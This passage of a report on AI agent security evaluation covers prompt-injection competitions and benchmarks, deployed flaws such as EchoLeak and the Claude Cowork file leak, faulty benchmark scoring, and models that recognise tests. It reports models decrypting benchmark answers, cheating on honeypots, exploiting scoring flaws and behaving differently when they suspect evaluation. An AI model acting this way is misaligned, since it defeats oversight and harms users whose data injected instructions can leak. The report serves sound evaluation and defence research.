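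The averages also hide large differences between models in individual scenarios. Opus 4.6 revealed a previous user's password in 9 of 15 contests, while the other two models each did so in one. Gemini accepted a research paper on the basis of forged authority in 8 of 15, and the others never did. Repeating the tests with more contests confirmed both differences. The researchers then added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. In a test of 45 contests per scenario, successful attacks fell from 13 to none in the research-paper scenario but stayed at 18 in the password scenario. A developer who tested only one of these scenarios would have concluded that the new paragraph either solved the problem or was useless.

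### Competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a month-long public competition with $171,800 in prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents that used 22 different models. Each of the 44 scenarios had a rule that the agent must not break, such as never showing one patient another's medical records. AI judges scored the attempts, and experts from UK and US government institutes settled appeals.

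More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The researchers' own average is 12.7%, possibly because they calculate success per user session rather than per attempt. By their measure, attackers succeeded 27.1% of the time when they hid instructions in outside material and 5.7% when they talked to the agent directly. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario, so the attack success rate counted by scenario was 100%.

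More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two had similar abilities. Giving a model more time to reason had little consistent effect on its robustness.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks to make a fixed set, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. A fixed set can therefore be very demanding if people have already adapted the attacks in it.

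Gray Swan held another competition in late 2025, limited to hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action and an AI judge checked the reply.

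This time 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3.2% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini failed at least once in all 37. Successes continued at a fairly steady rate, so the participants had not run out of attacks when the competition ended. The correlation between capability and robustness was again weak and could have arisen by chance.

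The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. The result of a fixed test therefore depends heavily on which model its attacks first worked on. Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they had not worked on any closed model. A company could run this set on any closed model in the study and report an attack success rate of about zero, although participants had broken all of those models with other attacks.

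CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes competitions as particularly useful for models that already resist known attacks. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has started a three-week bounty programme for attacks on agents as companies actually deploy them.

### A fixed test of a complete agent

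OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers, with access to their files and email. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 attack cases for it from five lines of work, including healthcare and law. Each case is a conversation of 64 turns, most of them ordinary work. Partway through, the agent encounters a prompt injection in a web page, an email or a skill file (a file of working instructions that the agent treats as trustworthy).

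The researchers ran each case three times, making 2,520 runs across all models and frameworks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent fully completed the harmful action in at least two of the three. Attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61% against Kimi K2.5, 68% against DeepSeek V3 and 75% against GPT-5.1. They succeeded most often through skill files and least often through web pages. Sonnet never forwarded passwords or destroyed data, whereas GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

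These rates are much higher than those in the competitions, partly because the researchers had refined their attacks against leading models before fixing the set. The rates exclude failed attempts from that stage, whereas competition rates include them. The two-out-of-three rule, however, lowers the rates. An attack that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 22% chance of succeeding in at least two of three, but a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, which may be all an attacker needs.

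Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet in two other agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The overall rate rose from 40% to 46% in one and 49% in the other. With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance. In the second framework, email replaced skill files as the most effective route. A test result for a model may therefore not apply to a product that runs the same model in different software, which is the fifth gap.

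### What developers report in 2026

The table gives recent figures for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | At least one success in 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART, 19 scenarios | 0.1% and near zero | 1 and 100 attempts |
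| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards off | 31.5% | Each attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards on | 0.5% | Each attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by another AI model | 0.05% | Each attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in outside material | 3.77% | Each attempt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Attacks from the late-2025 competition | 16% | Each attack, run once |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

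Results on a fixed set of attacks can improve quickly, as Mythos Preview's score on ART shows (*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card). A year earlier, ten attacks from the same benchmark had broken nearly every scenario. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, had already called recent models' progress "incredible" but warned that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security.

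Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the attacks. After the late-2025 competition, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that participants had used on their models, and training on such attacks makes later models better at resisting similar ones. This training is useful if real attackers use similar attacks, but it makes the benchmark a weaker guide to how models handle new ones. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in 5.9% of attempts in Anthropic's browser test with safeguards off. The tasks differ, so this does not prove that the ART score is misleading, but it shows that 0.1% is not a general failure rate for the model.

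In the same test, safeguards outside the model cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than 98%. With safeguards on and the model's reasoning switched off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. By the 3/n rule, up to about 2% of similar environments could still be vulnerable to the same attackers. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that attackers who study the safeguards could do better.

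OpenAI has broadened its reporting. In April 2026, its GPT-5.5 system card covered only known attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. In June, the GPT-5.6 card gave Sol a perfect score of 1.000 on connectors but 0.910 when the model called other software functions, according to the security company NeuralTrust. The connector score alone could have suggested that the problem was solved. The figures in the table are from an August update, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For direct attacks, OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful prompt injections.

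OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks it to carry out harmful tasks as an agent, such as committing fraud. That kind of safety is different from resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI also cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures" in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". NIST attached much the same warning to FIPS 140-2.

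The figures here for Google's models come from outside tests. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro did much better. In an earlier comparison of system cards, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic had published how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts.

### Flaws in deployed agents

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak internal information to the sender without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for detecting prompt injections. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it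 knew of no affected customers.

Microsoft is not known to have published prompt-injection results for Copilot before the EchoLeak disclosure. EchoLeak therefore shows that a deployed agent and its filter were vulnerable, but it does not show that Copilot had passed an evaluation suite that missed the vulnerability.

More was public about Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on files on the user's computer. In January 2026, days after its launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that instructions in a document could make the agent send the user's files to an attacker. Cowork blocked most outside connections but allowed those to Anthropic's own servers, where the attacker could also have an account. Anthropic had warned users about prompt injection at launch, and had published the Opus 4.5 figures in the table two months earlier. Those figures were hardly a pass, since they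 showed that a persistent attacker would succeed in most scenarios. They were also another example of the fifth gap, because they measured how often the model obeyed injected instructions, not whether a particular product left a way for data to get out.

Security researchers found both of these flaws, but attackers have also used prompt injection. Wei and colleagues cite a December 2025 report by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, as documenting the first confirmed real-world incident.

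The evidence from deployed agents is therefore weaker than the evidence from cryptographic products. Apple's CoreCrypto held official validations while it contained the flaw that Mouha and Celi found, but none of these agents is known to have passed a demanding public test of the relevant attack and then failed in use.

### From test results to real risk

Competitions make attacks easier. In the late-2025 competition, participants could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They could try as often as they liked, for free, without risking a blocked account or a call to the police. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

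An attacker can realistically make many attempts against a widely sold agent, however, by buying the same product, practising on it in private and then sending only the attack that worked. To test how well this might work, Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks in fresh sessions. The sequences succeeded again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different one. Practice is less useful against a company's private agent, because the attacker would have to guess its instructions and tools.

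Competitions can also make agents look safer than they are. In this one, attackers could not continue the conversation after the agent's first response, and they had to hide the attack from the user, which some real attackers may not bother to do. The success rate per attempt falls when participants try many bad ideas and rises when they reuse a successful attack across scenarios. The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded depends less on these habits, but it rises with the number of participants and the time they have.

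Fixed sets of attacks are better for comparing two versions of an agent or checking that a repair still works, because every model faces the same attacks. Like Wycheproof's test vectors, they leave out attacks invented later, so an attack success rate near zero may only mean that the attacks are old.

Neither kind of test measures how often an agent will face an attack. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails a day, one email in 10,000 contains a skilled attack, and each attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. The agent's owner could expect one successful attack about every five and a half years. A company with a million such customers could expect 500 a day.

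## Flaws in AI benchmarks, and models that recognise tests

An attack success rate, like any other score on an eval suite, is only as accurate as the program or judge that grades it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built". Researchers who have audited such suites have often found mistakes.

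### An agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks, which are public eval suites for comparing AI systems. Seven had faulty tasks, which an agent can pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. Seven had faulty scoring, which grades the agent's work incorrectly. All ten fell short in how they reported results. The table shows some of the flaws, including one in CVE-Bench, an eleventh benchmark that the researchers repaired.

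| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Counted doing nothing as success on impossible requests | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Left its test files where the agent could change them | An agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tried too narrow a range of inputs | About 31 percentage points too high |
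| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Matched text loosely and relied on an unchecked AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Relied on live websites that later changed | 28 percentage points too low |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | Counted some attacks as successful without checking that they had worked | 32.5% too high |

The τ-bench airline tasks include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the scoring program checks only that the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies passes. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35%.

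Safety tests are especially prone to this mistake because they often reward an agent for not doing something. An agent that never acts has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little unless the testers also report how much useful work the agent did.

Most of these flaws are examples of the fourth gap, a wrong expected answer. The flaw in KernelBench is an example of the first gap, a valid input never tried. KernelBench runs each program on random numbers but never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so a program that fails on other shapes can still pass. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working because websites changed after the benchmark's release. This can't happen to the test vectors for a hash function, because the correct digest of a message never changes.

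The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent could score by exploiting the flaw, and are not evidence that any leading agent did so. The KernelBench figure is more worrying because it comes from code that an AI system wrote. Zhu and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not apply to benchmarks in general, but these are the ones AI companies cite.

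The study also produced a checklist for people who build benchmarks, and some have started to use it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark whose builders checked it against the list. A pilot study had exposed shortcuts, so they kept the test data away from the agent and had a second agent compute the scores. A third agent looks for signs that the first has gamed the test. The builders say the main remaining gap is that they have no comparison with human researchers. Such self-checks are useful, but builders may miss problems that an outside auditor would find.

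### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

For a time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of how well AI systems write software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the report and the code, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI built this version in 2024 from a larger set, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems.

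In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models or flaws in the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

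In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests, for example, imported a function by a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description left out. The other seven had various faults.

We can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found hard. Even so, a model that failed only those 82 problems, 16.4% of the 500, would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

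A model can score higher on a benchmark if it already knows the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a particular parameter that the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes.

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes its questions or answers. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems that each model remembered, so the effect on their scores is unclear.

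The strict tests are examples of the fourth gap, and the contamination is an example of the sixth, in which a system is fitted to the test. Only a dishonest manufacturer would have fitted a DES device to its published tests, but a language model can be fitted to its tests by accident, because developers train it on huge amounts of public code that may contain the answers.

Some of the tests were also too lenient. According to earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues, incorrect repairs passed on 5.2% of the problems, and 24% of the top 50 places in the ranking were wrong as a result. OpenAI now recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

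### Code that works and can still be attacked

Even after its tasks and scoring are repaired, a benchmark may lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure the quality it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed how 445 articles from leading conferences had handled construct validity, and warned that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading. One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank systems similarly, and tests of different abilities should not agree too closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks from the social sciences and applies them to 56 AI benchmarks.

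Programming benchmarks usually measure whether code does what the user asked. But an online shop can take orders correctly and still let a stranger read every customer's address. *BaxBench* (2025) tests both functionality and security on 392 tasks, which combine 28 kinds of server program with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers run functional tests on each program that a model writes and then try to attack it.

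Researchers tested 11 models, and even the best rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure. The best model's programs passed the functional tests on about 60% of tasks. On average, the researchers could exploit around half of the programs that passed. At that rate, a model that passed the functional tests on 60% of tasks would write programs that both worked and withstood the attacks on only about 30%.

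This is the closest AI counterpart to the cryptographic cases, because the same program passes the functional tests and fails the security tests. The failure usually comes from the second gap, hostile input that the functional tests don't include. The true rate of insecure programs is probably higher, since the researchers could detect only weaknesses to the attacks they tried. The models date from early 2025 and today's are much better programmers, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes. They are better evidence that functional tests can't replace security tests.

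### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

A model that has never seen a test's answers may still work out that it is being tested. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the benchmark, found its encrypted answers and decrypted them. Encrypting a benchmark's answers protects them from accidental use in training, but offers little protection against an agent that can identify the benchmark and write code.

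The concern with safety tests is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in two main ways. They can search the model's written reasoning for statements that it is probably being tested, but this misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. They can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

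Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, for signs that the model was treating situations as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from the model's system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

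Other testers measure models' awareness of being evaluated differently. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This figure is compatible with Anthropic's 43%, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in its November system card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

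Both developers say this weakens their evidence. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2's awareness makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that awareness might be more common than the company believed. OpenAI advises readers to consider the lack of observed failures in GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

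Correcting a test result for test awareness requires knowing how often the model recognises the test and how much this changes its behaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of runs when it thinks the work is real and in 5% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 17.5%. If a later version recognises 96% of them and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 6%. The developer would see a large apparent improvement in safety, although the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

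cheema's main criticism is that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, either in direction or in size. The 43% figure shows that recognition often affected a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become stronger during alignment training, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. They suppressed these patterns one at a time. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suppressing the pattern for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour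 depended on noticing the test. But the same pattern might also help the model notice real fraud, and suppressing it would then do harm outside tests too.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse. The task was a honeypot, which deliberately offers a chance to cheat. After peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

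Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. However, it exploited an unintended flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and peralice suspects that the model has mainly become better at recognising honeypots. The experiment with the added line covered a single task, and peralice calls the results of a few days' work very tentative.

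The best counter-evidence is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in comparable situations in real use. During long tasks, the agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas they should have done better if they behaved well only when tested.

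Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate, and giving it a wrong objective substantially lowered the rate. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. A model that treats a test as a measure of persistence, for instance, might continue past a warning that would stop it in real use.

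These results may conflict with peralice's less than they seem to. The line peralice added may have worked because it included a strong hint about the objective, namely that the benchmark measured how agents behave. But Fable 5.1 barely changed when given the same hint, so models differ in how they use such information.

A model's belief that it is being tested therefore predicts its behaviour poorly on its own, so testers also need to know what the model thinks they are looking for. The comparison with real use is also uncertain, because it depends on how well Hsu and Arnesen matched the two sets of situations.

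### What is new compared with software fitted to a test

When software is fitted to a fixed test set, or a model recognises that it is being tested, the test results don't carry over to other conditions. Neither problem is unique to AI. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to run their pollution controls fully only during those tests.

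Volkswagen's engineers had to write that rule, and an investigator could look for it in the code, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Its training data includes a lot of text about AI evaluation, and it can detect signs of a test such as an email address that looks invented or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.5 suggest that alignment training can strengthen this tendency, even if the developers want to weaken it.

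The usual remedy, fresh test inputs, is also less effective here. It stops a model from passing with memorised answers, but the model can still recognise a new test from its style. Testers therefore have to make the whole situation realistic, which is harder than changing the inputs.

Software fitted to a test almost always looks better in the test than in use, so a buyer knows to adjust the result downward. With language models, the direction of the error is uncertain. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about the benchmark, while the six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests than in use.

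Testers can at least change what a model believes about its situation and measure the effect. This becomes difficult when the model recognises the test in nearly every run. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique of the GPT-6 Astra system card, notes that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded in almost every run of one honeypot test. That leaves too few other runs for a useful comparison.

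OpenAI has also tried to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes removing identifying details from real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model continue them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists such simulations alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Replayed conversations should contain fewer of the signs by which a model can recognise an artificial test. They show how a model handles past users' requests, but may include few examples of what a determined attacker would try next.

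## How far the history of cryptographic testing applies to AI agents

Fixed tests have already overstated how well AI agents resist attack, so there is reason for caution even without the example of cryptography. Cryptography adds a longer record of testing on an easier problem. Its testers had exact standards, repeatable outputs and about fifty years to improve their methods, yet some of the software that passed was still exploitable. Whether this means that passing an eval suite is even weaker evidence of security for AI agents depends on how alike the two situations are.

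1. An attacker can choose some of what an agent reads, as an attacker can choose what a cryptographic library receives.
2. A fixed eval suite contains only inputs that its builders thought of, many of them taken from known attacks.
3. The agent that people use differs from the one that the testers examined.
4. Therefore a good score on a fixed suite does not, by itself, give assurance that the agent is secure in use.

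If an attacker can pick an input outside the test suite, an agent's score puts no limit on the attacker's chance of success, even if the agent hasn't changed since the test. If the agent has changed, the score may no longer apply, however complete the suite was. The cryptographic cases can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because researchers mostly publish the cases in which they found a flaw.

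### Who makes the comparison

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which came out of a computer-security workshop, urges security researchers to be as sceptical of agent benchmarks as of any other security claim. In *Evasive Intelligence* (2026), Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues compare evaluating agents with analysing malware, since both agents and malware may behave differently when observed. They compare only the methods and do not claim that agents are malware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites aviation, nuclear regulation and cybersecurity as evidence that written standards alone cannot prevent failures. It adds that some AI risks, such as tampering with training data, don't fit existing audits.

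Others compare AI with industries where the main danger is accidents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that AI evaluators can borrow reliability measures from aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is more doubtful, because those industries' traditional methods rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. Even if those methods transfer poorly to AI, that is no reason to trust benchmark scores more.

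### Does an attacker choose the input?

An attacker can choose part of an agent's input if the agent reads email, web pages or documents from strangers. An attacker has much less opportunity to do this if the agent only reformats a company's own sales tables.

Many harms also need no attacker. For example, an agent may misread a request and delete a database. Average failure rates are informative for such errors because nobody is searching for inputs that make the agent fail. If an agent completes 3,000 realistic tasks without a destructive mistake, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. A company that gives it 10,000 similar tasks a month should therefore plan for up to ten such mistakes in that time, and can decide whether that is too many. Aviation is a better model than cryptography here, because aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on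 how serious a failure would be.

The test tasks still have to resemble the real ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

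### Do the tests contain only known attacks?

A fixed test suite can't contain an attack that nobody had thought of when its builders finished it. But evaluators can also hire people to attack an agent for a month, or run a program that keeps revising its attacks. Cryptographers similarly added fuzzing to their test vectors. The argument therefore applies fully to a score on a fixed set of attacks, but less strongly to a report from skilled testers who adapted as they went.

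Automated scoring further narrows what a suite tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that evaluators who automate their scoring may drift towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. For example, a program can easily check whether a file left a mock inbox, but not whether the agent's summary of the file misled its reader.

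### Is the deployed agent the tested one?

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience evaluating products for Common Criteria certificates at one accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Each certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, at one time, and the vendor may exclude the features customers use most from the evaluation. Some of the algorithm certificates behind these products cover a library but not the key size in use, some come from tests on a different processor, and others predate the latest patch. Patel does not estimate how often these problems occur.

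Buyers of cryptographic software can check its version number or compare the file's hash with that of the tested file, but customers of a hosted AI model usually can't do either. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model's public name stays the same when its developer changes the weights, safety filters or server software. The premise that a deployed product may differ from the tested one is therefore stronger for AI agents than for cryptographic products.

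### Where agents are harder to test

Cryptographers define security as a game with an exact rule for when the attacker has won. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks for AI models, uses such rules to score attacks automatically. No comparable rule defines when an AI agent has handled someone's email safely. Testers can write a rule for one bad outcome, such as sending a particular file to an outsider, but no standard lists every bad outcome.

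It is also hard to show that a system refused something for the right reason. Patel gives the example of a device that should reject a wrong password over SSH. A recording of the network traffic shows an encrypted exchange and a closed connection, but not why it closed. With an agent, there are more possible reasons. An agent that doesn't carry out an injected instruction may have recognised the attack, failed to open the document or realised it was in a test. A suite that records only the outcome scores all three as successes.

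A single test run is less informative when an agent's outputs are random. The researchers at Princeton University ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task, and the same agent often got different results under identical conditions. If an agent with a 70% success rate always succeeds on the same tasks, a developer can identify the others and keep the agent away from them. If it instead has an independent 70% chance of success on every task, it will complete only about 17% of tasks in all five runs, and nobody can predict which. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so *Agentic AI Security* (2025) recommends reporting results for several numbers of attempts.

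Better models may not solve this problem quickly. In the Princeton study, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and today's models are newer than any they tested.

### Where agents are easier to protect

An operator can limit the damage a fooled agent does. An agent without permission to send email outside the company can't email a file to a stranger, whatever instructions it reads. Ordinary software enforces that limit, and testers can check that software more thoroughly than they can check a language model. The operator can also log every action and require a person to approve payments. Cryptographic products offer fewer such options, because a chip that leaks its secret key has already lost what it was built to protect.

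These limits have drawbacks. Each approval takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and Claude Cowork's network restrictions still left a route through Anthropic's own servers. Bengio and colleagues describe layers of safeguards as the usual approach, but no combination of them is perfectly reliable.

Developers can repair a hosted agent for everyone at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, whereas many owners of cards with the ROCA flaw could not update the faulty library. However, developers can change a hosted agent just as quickly, which makes earlier test results less reliable. They also can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

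The history of cryptographic testing is therefore most relevant to agents that read material from strangers and can take damaging actions without approval. It has little relevance to an agent that drafts text for a person to check.

### The case for eval suites

A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If an agent sends a protected file to an outsider in a test, the developers know that it can do so, provided the test was scored correctly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a system is safe to deploy. That conclusion is about relying on good scores, so a bad score is still just as much of a warning.

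Developers can also use test suites to check whether an old flaw has returned, although they must repeat each test many times because an agent's outputs are random. Running a suite takes so few resources that developers can do it after every change. The International Network recommends automated tests as a baseline or for screening, alongside periodic human review.

Shared tests let buyers compare products, which is difficult when each developer reports results on its own tasks. NIST has started a programme called AITE that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text. Buyers also need to know whether a small difference in scores is due to chance. NIST has published statistical methods for estimating this uncertainty and tried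 them on 22 models and three benchmarks.

### Guidance and incident reports

Cryptographers responded to flaws by writing new tests, disclosing vulnerabilities after giving vendors time to fix them, commissioning outside audits and limiting the claims made in certificates. The AI field has early versions of all these responses, most of them voluntary.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and recommends making only qualified claims. NIST accepts that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and warn readers that a single run does not establish that an agent is reliable.

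In August, NIST published a draft framework for organisations that want to build evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, covers how to measure how much AI improves what people can do. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that is also in the new name of NIST's AI centre, formerly CAISI. This guidance covers measurement and reporting but, unlike FIPS 140 validation, does not set tests that a product must pass.

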